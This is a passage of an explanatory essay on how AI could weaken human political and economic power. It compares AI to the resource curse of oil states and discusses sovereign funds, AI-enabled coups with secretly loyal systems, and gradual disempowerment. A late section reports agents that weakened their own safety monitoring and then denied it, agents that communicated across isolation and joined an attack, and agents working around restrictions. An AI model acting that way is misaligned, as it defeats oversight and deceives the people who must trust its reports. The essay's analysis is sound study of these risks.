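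Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, so even Saudi Arabia has reason to develop its people's skills, and oil states still need human officials and soldiers. They suggest watching where governments get their money to tell whether the curse has begun. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

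By this measure, the United States is still far from a rentier state. More than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes. Some of that is tax on dividends and capital gains, so revenue could start shifting from wages to capital within the income tax, before corporate tax revenue rose. A high share of resource revenue need not end democracy, as Norway shows.

### Replacing soldiers and officials

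A government that doesn't need to tax its people may still need them to carry out its orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders and soldiers held back from removing the lawmakers, who voted within hours to end martial law.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many people, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn others. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a very small group could manage without that cooperation. They describe three ways this could happen:

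- A head of state or company could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to one person and not to the law.
- Someone with access to the training process could build in a secret loyalty that later users fail to notice, even when they train new systems with the old ones.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or persuade far better than anyone who might stop them.

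The argument applies to democracies as well as dictatorships, so Norway's example is less reassuring. Citizens could keep the vote and still no longer be protected by officials who refuse illegal orders.

It remains a forecast about systems that can do whole jobs in the physical world, and armies usually take years to buy and test new weapons. The same technology could make a coup harder. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments require AI systems to refuse illegal orders, have independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable ones. A soldier may obey an illegal order out of fear, which a well-designed machine would not feel. But somebody has to decide which orders the machine treats as illegal, and a would-be dictator would try to control that decision.

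### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel accept that a robotic army would make revolutions easier to suppress, but they doubt that democracy must therefore collapse. People can have power because production needs them or because they can cause destruction. As AI takes away the first kind of power, it may spread the second, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. Trammell and Patel want societies to design some form of widely shared power that gives people a say in laws and in who gets what, without citizens having to threaten mass destruction. They compare this to people going to the gym, rather than returning to the fields, once physical work no longer kept them fit.

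Drago and Laine want to steer technology so that people stay economically useful, but Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep labor essential forever.

Nigeria is a discouraging example of what people in an oil state can gain by threatening disruption. In the 2000s, armed groups in the Niger Delta attacked pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, and the country's oil output fell sharply. In 2009 the government offered an amnesty and then paid monthly stipends to roughly 30,000 people it recognized as former fighters. The attacks won money for people the government had reason to fear, but not for the region's other residents. Unlike the vote, which gives every adult the same power, the ability to destroy belongs mainly to people who are ruthless or well armed. A government facing many such threats would also have a strong excuse for mass surveillance.

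Trammell and Patel also reply, more persuasively, that redistribution gets easier once high taxes no longer discourage work. But this helps only while democracy survives, and owners would still have strong reasons to resist redistribution.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

Oil revenue now goes largely to governments, but AI profits go first to private companies. That makes AI more like oil before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the profits. Andersen and Ross found no strong resource curse in that period. A state that needed tax from a handful of AI companies would have to bargain with them, much as kings once bargained with landowners, and the companies might gain the influence that taxpayers lost. Citizens could then be as badly off as they are in a rentier state.

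Competition matters more in AI than in oil because rival developers can build similar models, while nobody can copy an oil field. Price competition between developers could leave little rent for a government to live on.

The comparison with oil also understates how large the change from AI could be. Norway kept its democracy with oil, but its other industries still needed workers. No established democracy has been through a period when almost nobody's work was needed, so the reassuring result from Wiens and colleagues may not hold in that case.

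About two-thirds of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, who do most of the private sector's work, cannot vote and can face deportation if they cause trouble. Citizens live partly on income from oil and foreigners' labor. Many citizens have secure jobs and free health care but limited political power, a combination that could also exist in an automated economy.

### Norway's fund and Alaska's dividend

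If AI made most income go to owners, governments could try to make everyone an owner. Two places have long done this with oil.

Norway puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests only abroad, to avoid overheating the economy at home. Under the spending rule, the government should on average use no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, currently set at 3 percent a year. At the end of 2025 the fund held roughly $2 trillion, or about $360,000 for each Norwegian. Parliament spends the money through the ordinary budget, on things like hospitals and pensions, rather than paying it directly to citizens. This money covers roughly a quarter of the budget.

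A 1976 amendment to Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties and similar income into a permanent fund. Legislators can spend the fund's earnings but not the principal. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend. The dividend has ranged from a few hundred dollars to $3,284 in 2022, and was $1,000 in 2025.

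Calls to share ownership of AI multiplied in 2026. In ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, Delilah Rothenberg, who runs a nonprofit that works with investors on inequality, describes three familiar ideas. A universal basic income would make regular cash payments to everyone. A universal basic capital fund would give everyone a stake in investments. A sovereign wealth fund would hold AI wealth for the public, as Norway's fund does with oil wealth.

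Norway's fund is hard to copy in a country with many more people. Rothenberg puts the combined value of the six largest American technology companies at more than $20 trillion. A public fund that owned a tenth of them would be about as large as Norway's, but each American's share would be only about $5,900, which would pay less than $180 a year at a 3 percent payout. Paying every American $12,000 a year at the same rate would require a fund of about $136 trillion, and all American companies together are worth $93 trillion today. Such a fund becomes realistic only if AI makes companies far more valuable, and the public would do best to buy its stake before that happened.

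### Whether a dividend gives citizens power

A dividend gives people income, some of which they can spend on political activity, and a reason to watch the fund that pays it. In 1999, Alaska's leaders asked voters whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on government services, and 83 percent said no.

The dividend was less secure than that vote suggested. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the money, and legislators now set the amount every year. The dividend itself gives Alaskans no protection against cuts, but they can vote out the legislators who make them.

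Kuwaitis have received similar payments without that protection. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free basic food for more than a year. The cash payment was larger than any dividend Alaska has paid, but it was a gift, and the emir could decide whether to repeat it.

Owning shares through a public fund adds only modest power over companies. Norway's fund votes at shareholder meetings under rules that the country's elected government sets. In November 2025 it voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but it owned only about 1 percent of Tesla, and more than 75 percent of the votes were in favor. At a company whose founder holds shares with ten votes each, even a much larger public stake might not change the outcome of a vote.

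Rothenberg makes a related complaint that all three familiar proposals leave concentrated power alone and have households depend on modest payments, without direct ownership or a say in management. Her alternative begins with drivers who lose work to self-driving taxis. Cities would grant permits only to taxi operators that pay a share of fares into a trust the drivers govern. The trust would pay some income now, hold a limited stake in the operating company, and put the rest into individual investment accounts. At the suggested rate of 15 percent, a taxi earning $100,000 a year in fares would contribute $15,000.

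The drivers would have real control over the trust but much less over the company. The plan also depends on cities being willing to demand the money and on companies wanting access to city streets. People who never had a job to lose would need some other claim to the money.

A very large public fund could turn the government itself into a rentier, because officials who controlled most AI income would no longer need to tax anyone. Todd Moss, Caroline Lambert and Stephanie Majerowicz proposed a way for oil states to avoid this in *Oil to Cash* (2015). The government would pay oil revenue directly to citizens and then tax part of it back, so it would have to ask them for money and explain how it spent it. The same could work for AI income, but a government that already lived on that income would have little reason to agree. Voters would have a better chance of getting such a rule into law while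 the government still depended on taxing their wages.

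## The gradual loss of human control to AI systems

In an oil state, somebody is still in charge. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament, and he or a successor could bring it back. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues describe a future in which even the people at the top lose control. In this account, companies, governments and audiences keep choosing AI over people because it does the job better, until what people want has little effect on what happens. This happens without an AI rebellion or a coup. *Position*, the version presented at a machine learning conference that year, includes decision-making, art and companionship, as well as paid work, among the roles people could lose.

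### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments serve human interests only roughly, since they also produce wars and pollution. Still, people have become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary from a nonprofit that gives career advice, divides the argument into six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests fairly well.
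2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
3. Systems that rely more on AI and less on people will serve people less well.
4. AI will win many important roles, partly because it can pursue its instructions more ruthlessly than a person would.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to do the same.
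6. People could therefore lose their influence over all of these systems, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People deliberately use votes and purchases to control institutions. Institutions also need human workers, which gives people a form of control that nobody designed. For example, the engineers who run a city's water supply also drink the water, and they will object if it makes their children ill. Kulveit and colleagues think that millions of people in ordinary jobs keep institutions tolerable in this way. If machines did those jobs, people would have to rely entirely on formal controls such as elections.

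David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that elections are strong enough. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that citizens' control over governments is already weak, and that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries mainly because free, property-owning citizens produced the most growth. This is a strong form of step 4 of the argument about AI, and the evidence for this version is no better. Oil seems to have kept dictatorships in power, but it has not clearly destroyed existing democracies.

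### How competition replaces people

Economists usually argue that machines won't leave everyone unemployed because there is always more useful work to do, and people can do some of it at some wage even if machines are better at everything. Duvenaud accepts this but points out that a person's work may be worth less to an employer than the overhead of employing them. Suppose a company can rent a machine for $20 an hour that checks 100 invoices an hour, or 20 cents an invoice. The work of a person who checks 10 an hour is then worth $2 an hour to the company. If a desk, a supervisor and correcting mistakes cost $3 an hour, the company would lose money even if the person worked for nothing.

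Duvenaud compares this to hiring 12-year-olds, whom employers would not want even at a dollar an hour. He expects that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation will one day seem as irresponsible as letting a visiting child perform it.

Managers can keep their jobs but lose control over decisions. In a scenario that 80,000 Hours describes, a financial firm adopts an AI trading system, beats its competitors and feels more powerful than before. The competitors copy it. Some years later, a corporate board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The directors can still vote, but they rarely try to overrule the AI because doing so costs the company too much.

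Owners may lose control to AI systems even if none of them wants to. In a hypothetical market with two companies, each can either have managers review its AI's decisions or let the AI act alone, which is faster. The table gives one company's yearly profit.

| | Competitor keeps human review | Competitor drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps human review | $10 million | $2 million |
| Company drops it | $15 million | $7 million |

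The company earns more by dropping the review, whatever the competitor does. Both therefore drop it and make $7 million each, although they would have made $10 million if both had kept it. A law could require the review, but it would not bind foreign competitors.

Before AI runs whole companies, people will mostly compete with other people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looked for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to rate such exchanges more highly than others. The researchers connect this to Kulveit's argument. If teams that defer to AI get more done than people working without it, they will win the work even when the results reflect values that people working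 without AI would not share. These exchanges were most common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, so the study is only indirect evidence about workplaces.

Governments would face similar pressure. Duvenaud expects people without jobs to live on a basic income and to be able to get richer only by campaigning for larger payments. Politics would then become a constant fight over money, and countries that excluded their citizens from politics would be more stable and grow faster. This part of the argument is speculative. Retired people already live largely on public payments and defend them vigorously at elections, and democracies have coped, though workers still pay for those pensions.

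The least familiar part of the theory is about culture, and Duvenaud credits it to Kulveit. Customs that badly harmed a group used to make it lose out to other groups. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected sex and violence and no longer exists, although a crusade and the Inquisition also had a lot to do with its disappearance. Wealth and global communication have already weakened this check, and AI systems could weaken it further by producing ideas and passing them to one another with little human involvement. Giving everyone an obedient AI would not necessarily help. People who make clickbait already know it is bad for their viewers but make it because it pays, and an AI that served them faithfully would help them make more.

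An obvious weakness of the cultural argument is that if AI makes good films and essays almost free, groups that want people to stay in control can produce them too, and audiences can choose between them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that culture also shapes what audiences want, so audiences' choices are not an independent check.

### How losses spread and deepen

People who lost power in one area have often used another to recover it. Americans who could not compete with Standard Oil could still vote, and workers with little money could strike. Kulveit and colleagues fear that, with AI, losses in one area could instead lead to losses in others. Companies that need few workers could spend their profits to get rid of rules that slow automation. Governments that relied on those companies for revenue and weapons would have reason to agree, and AI-made news and entertainment could make the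 change seem normal. Duvenaud imagines a campaign against protections for humans on the grounds that they discriminate in favor of one species.

These connections could equally help people, who start with considerable control in all three areas. For instance, voters could protect incomes, and people with incomes could pay for the culture they wanted. Losses would spread only if competition weakened people in every area at about the same time, leaving them without enough control in any one area to restore it in the others. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this but no measurements.

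They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence compared with AI systems but may live better than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need to live. The first could lead to the second if people and machines compete for resources they both use, such as land and electricity. The figures below describe an imaginary economy.

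| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's income | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Income that AI-run organizations control | $20 | $1,800 | $19,800 |
| People's share of all income | 83% | 10% | 1% |
| Cost of people's food, housing and energy | $20 | $40 | $250 |

In the last column, people earn twice as much as today but cannot afford to live, because AI-run organizations have bid up the price of land and energy. Yet meeting everyone's needs would take only about 1 percent of this economy's income, so anyone with real power who cared even slightly about other people could cheaply prevent the worst outcome. Absolute disempowerment therefore requires that almost nobody with power cares about others, which is a much stronger condition than most people losing influence.

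*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale for human influence that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective control). A low score describes a single moment, and disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. The scale doesn't measure how that influence is divided among people. A democracy and a dictatorship could therefore both score close to 1, and a government that used the scale to watch for a loss of control to AI could miss a loss of democracy.

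### The corporation as a precedent

Companies already pursue goals that may not be shared by anyone in them. A cigarette maker's directors don't want people to die of cancer, its salespeople need a job, and many of its shareholders own it through index funds and never think about it. The company keeps selling cigarettes because the board would replace a chief executive who stopped, and shareholders would replace a board that let profits collapse. People who worry about AI often cite corporations as evidence that an organization can harm people without anyone intending it.

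A company can act only through people, who can refuse, leak or quit. Jeffrey Wigand, a former research executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, publicly accused the company in 1996 of manipulating the effects of nicotine. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested a contract to help the American military analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire. But employees are an unreliable check on companies, since cigarette makers had hidden what they knew for decades before Wigand spoke.

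AI could remove much of the protection that comes from employees' ability to refuse or report wrongdoing, because thousands of AI workers may be copies of one model. If 1,000 employees know about a crime and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent. If 1,000 identical copies had the same 0.5 percent chance but all made the same choice, the chance of a report would be only 0.5 percent. Real employees influence one another and real copies see different information, so the actual gap would be smaller. Developers could also train a model to report crimes, and then nearly every copy might do it, but this would give the developer a power of refusal that used to belong to the staff.

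The comparison between corporations and AI has several limits. A company's "goal" is shorthand for what its rules and incentives lead people to do, whereas a single AI system might hold a goal and plan for it. Corporations therefore resemble an economy full of AI systems more than they resemble any one system. Corporations also needed human workers and customers while they were helping to make people richer, so that record is weak evidence that companies needing neither would do the same.

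In other ways the comparison with companies makes AI look harder to control than it is. Engineers can copy a model, test it on thousands of invented situations and retrain it, and no chief executive can do that with a company's culture. Large companies tend to become slow and bureaucratic even though everyone inside can see it happening, which Duvenaud uses as an example of a problem that people understand but fail to fix. This bureaucracy has limited how far any one company can grow, and AI-run companies might not have that limit.

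### Three ways people could lose power

Power can shift from many people to a few, or from people to AI systems, and these two shifts can combine in at least three ways.

| Outcome | Who owns most AI and capital | Who makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule by owners | A few people | The same few people |
| Ownership in name only | People, whether few or many | AI systems |
| Comfort without control | Nearly everyone | AI systems, or a few officials who rely on them |

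Under rule by owners, AI does what its owners want and everyone else loses influence. Rose Hadshar, who has written about AI-enabled coups, told Qureshi in an interview that a small elite could gradually gain control of the world's main political and economic decisions without a coup. This is the most familiar of the dangers, and Hadshar says societies can draw on centuries of thinking about checks and balances.

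When ownership is in name only, people hold shares in companies but cannot direct what the companies do. The British monarchy is a rough parallel. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king neither sets the taxes nor decides how to spend them. A future shareholder might likewise have a legal right to an AI-run company's assets but no practical way to change what it does. But English kings lost power through open conflict. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. Their opponents wanted power for themselves, which an obedient AI would not.

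*How to Count AIs* proposes deliberately creating something close to this arrangement. AI systems would run legally recognized companies, called A-corps, which people would own. One objection is that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by putting AI in charge of more of the economy. *How to Count AIs* replies that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that owners will not willingly let an AI spend a company's assets on its own aims. But an owner's unwillingness offers less protection if the owner, like the board in the 80,000 Hours scenario, no longer understands the business well enough to notice what the AI is doing.

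Even if everyone owned a fair share of the wealth, people could live comfortably and still lose control to AI systems. A public fund could pay generous dividends while AI made nearly all the choices that mattered, and elections could continue but change little. The organization 80,000 Hours notes that some versions of this might look like a utopia, with kind and competent AI looking after everybody, and that humanity might even choose it deliberately. Many people today have almost no influence over national policy and care more about their health and income. But citizens without control would have no way to correct the AI if its idea of a good life slowly drifted away from theirs.

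A remedy for one of these outcomes can fail to prevent another. Giving everyone shares would prevent rule by owners, but shareholders could still have no real say. Requiring people to approve important AI decisions would keep humans involved, but it could also concentrate power in the few who approve them.

### Would owners keep control?

Trammell and Patel's forecast of ever-larger fortunes assumes that people keep owning the capital. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from their assumptions but finds the world they describe absurd. If AI systems are allowed to own property, the ones that invest best will end up with nearly everything. If they aren't, they will find it hard to trade with one another, and a property system that excludes the main participants in the economy may stop working.

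Mowshowitz also thinks AI systems could agree to respect one another's property while taking people's, as powerful groups have often done to rich but weak ones. Trammell and Patel themselves want heavy taxes on capital, which Mowshowitz considers a mild form of not respecting property. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares property claims against superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

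Mowshowitz accepts that a small group of people might keep control of the AI. That group would decide what everyone else received, and he thinks it would probably share some wealth but hold on to power. He doubts that voters would remain powerful once they supplied neither economic nor military strength. He would not mind great inequality if the political order were stable and ordinary people could live very well.

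His objection is strong against anyone who treats ownership as a fact of nature. Property depends on someone enforcing it, and revolutions and conquests have often wiped it out. But in those cases, other people took the property by force. If machines did the enforcing, ownership would last as long as the machines obeyed people who wanted it to last, so whether his objection holds depends on whom the AI obeys.

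Many AI safety researchers think that AI which reliably follows instructions would leave power with its owners. Before handing over a decision, an owner could ask the AI whether doing so would mean losing control later. An honest and capable system would answer correctly, and an owner who wanted to stay powerful would act on the answer. This would work even if owners were selfish and did not cooperate with one another. Their AI could also invest as skillfully as any other, so their share of the world's wealth need not shrink. On this view, gradual disempowerment is either a failure to make AI obedient or a concentration of power among people, and not a separate danger.

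Paul Christiano's *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019) examines how people could lose influence to AI systems by investing less in the future. If AI systems with goals of their own control 1 percent of all resources and people control 99 percent, people can copy whatever strategy works best for those systems and keep their lead. But people also want to spend money on living. If they devote only a tenth of their resources to future influence while the AI systems devote everything, the AI systems supply 1 unit out of 10.9, or about 9 percent, of the effort to shape the future, so people lose some influence but keep most of it.

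Duvenaud calls obedient AI with good foresight the biggest reason for hope, but he has two doubts. People can fail to prevent a disaster even when everyone sees it coming, as he thinks happened before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AI that is fully loyal to its user. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should not help people build bombs, and a government could also stop it from helping them organize an effective protest, while keeping unrestricted systems for itself. Better AI would make it easier to cooperate but would also strengthen the competitive pressures that displace people, and he does not claim to know which effect would be larger.

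Neither doubt fully answers the critics. If governments keep the best AI for themselves, the people who run them gain power, but humans remain in control. A failure to cooperate can explain why the two companies dropped human review. Honest advice would not have changed either company's choice, because the only one to keep the review would have made $2 million instead of $7 million. But the owners of both companies can still order changes if they will accept lower profits, so the example explains why people might hand over decisions, but not why they could never take them back.

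Kulveit and colleagues also reply that companies and governments will want AI that serves the institution rather than whoever leads it. A president whose AI was personally loyal could become a dictator, so officials and citizens would have good reason to forbid such AI. But AI that served the state might politely frustrate a president's attempts to change it. Leaders would then approve decisions they had not really made. Critics can respond that people write the institution's rules and could tell the AI to protect their ability to rewrite them. It is hard to know whether they would think of this in time.

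Mowshowitz endorses a sequence he attributes to Kulveit, in which people's share of capital falls toward zero, followed by their share of useful military force, their ability to threaten anyone, and finally their control of the state. The critics reject the first step. If owners' AI protects their capital, the later steps need not follow, at least for the owners.

#### What happened when AI agents exceeded their instructions

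The view that owners would keep power depends on AI systems following instructions, and in 2026 some did not. The evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI in October described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

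These cases show that the companies that build AI cannot yet rely on it to stay within its instructions, even in their own systems. A business or ministry that buys the same technology would probably understand it less well than they do. The cases do not show AI systems seeking power for its own sake. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, and OpenAI said its own two cases might be harmless over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation.

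The companies' responses are evidence that humans can keep control of AI systems. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its training. Both accepted some disadvantage to control their systems more closely, which would be surprising if competitive pressure were irresistible. But the companies took these measures after the agents had acted, and such corrections get harder as people depend more on the systems.

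The incidents also provide little evidence about the main concern of Kulveit and his colleagues, which is AI that does obey. If the agents had been perfectly reliable, none of these incidents would have happened, and companies might have handed over decisions faster.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a different criticism, that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, and they leave out the ones that might slow the process, such as strikes, protests and new laws. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better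 at organizing than the textile workers were.

Jedlička also argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and all withdraw their money. Fear of advanced AI could similarly cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives, a possibility Jedlička calls a social singularity. People whose jobs depend on AI companies might form one camp and those who had lost work to AI another. Jedlička considers a single worldwide slide into disempowerment unlikely because countries differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's ruling party tightly controls how companies use AI.

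In the 2026 American elections, voters rejected nearly every data center on the ballot, which supports the prediction that people will not stay passive. But resistance can fail, as it did for the British machine-breakers. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made their crime punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to make a future revolt even harder, but they barely develop this point, as Jedlička complains. If they are right, protest will work best while police forces and armies still consist of people.

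Duvenaud also doubts that the decline will be smooth. He thinks people's connection to government will probably weaken for a while, perhaps until machines make up much of the military, and that something faster, such as a coup, will then follow. In that case, the slow loss of influence would matter mostly because it left citizens unable to stop a sudden one, and the conflicts Jedlička describes would be part of this account instead of an objection to it.

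Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people and AI systems have in each area, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and taxing revenue from AI more heavily as that revenue grows. They also propose AI delegates that represent people's interests and can compete with other AI systems. A delegate might warn a pension saver that a fund was voting against the saver's wishes, or find the clause in a 900-page bill that removed a right to appeal. Delegates would be of little use to people whose government controlled what the delegates could detect.
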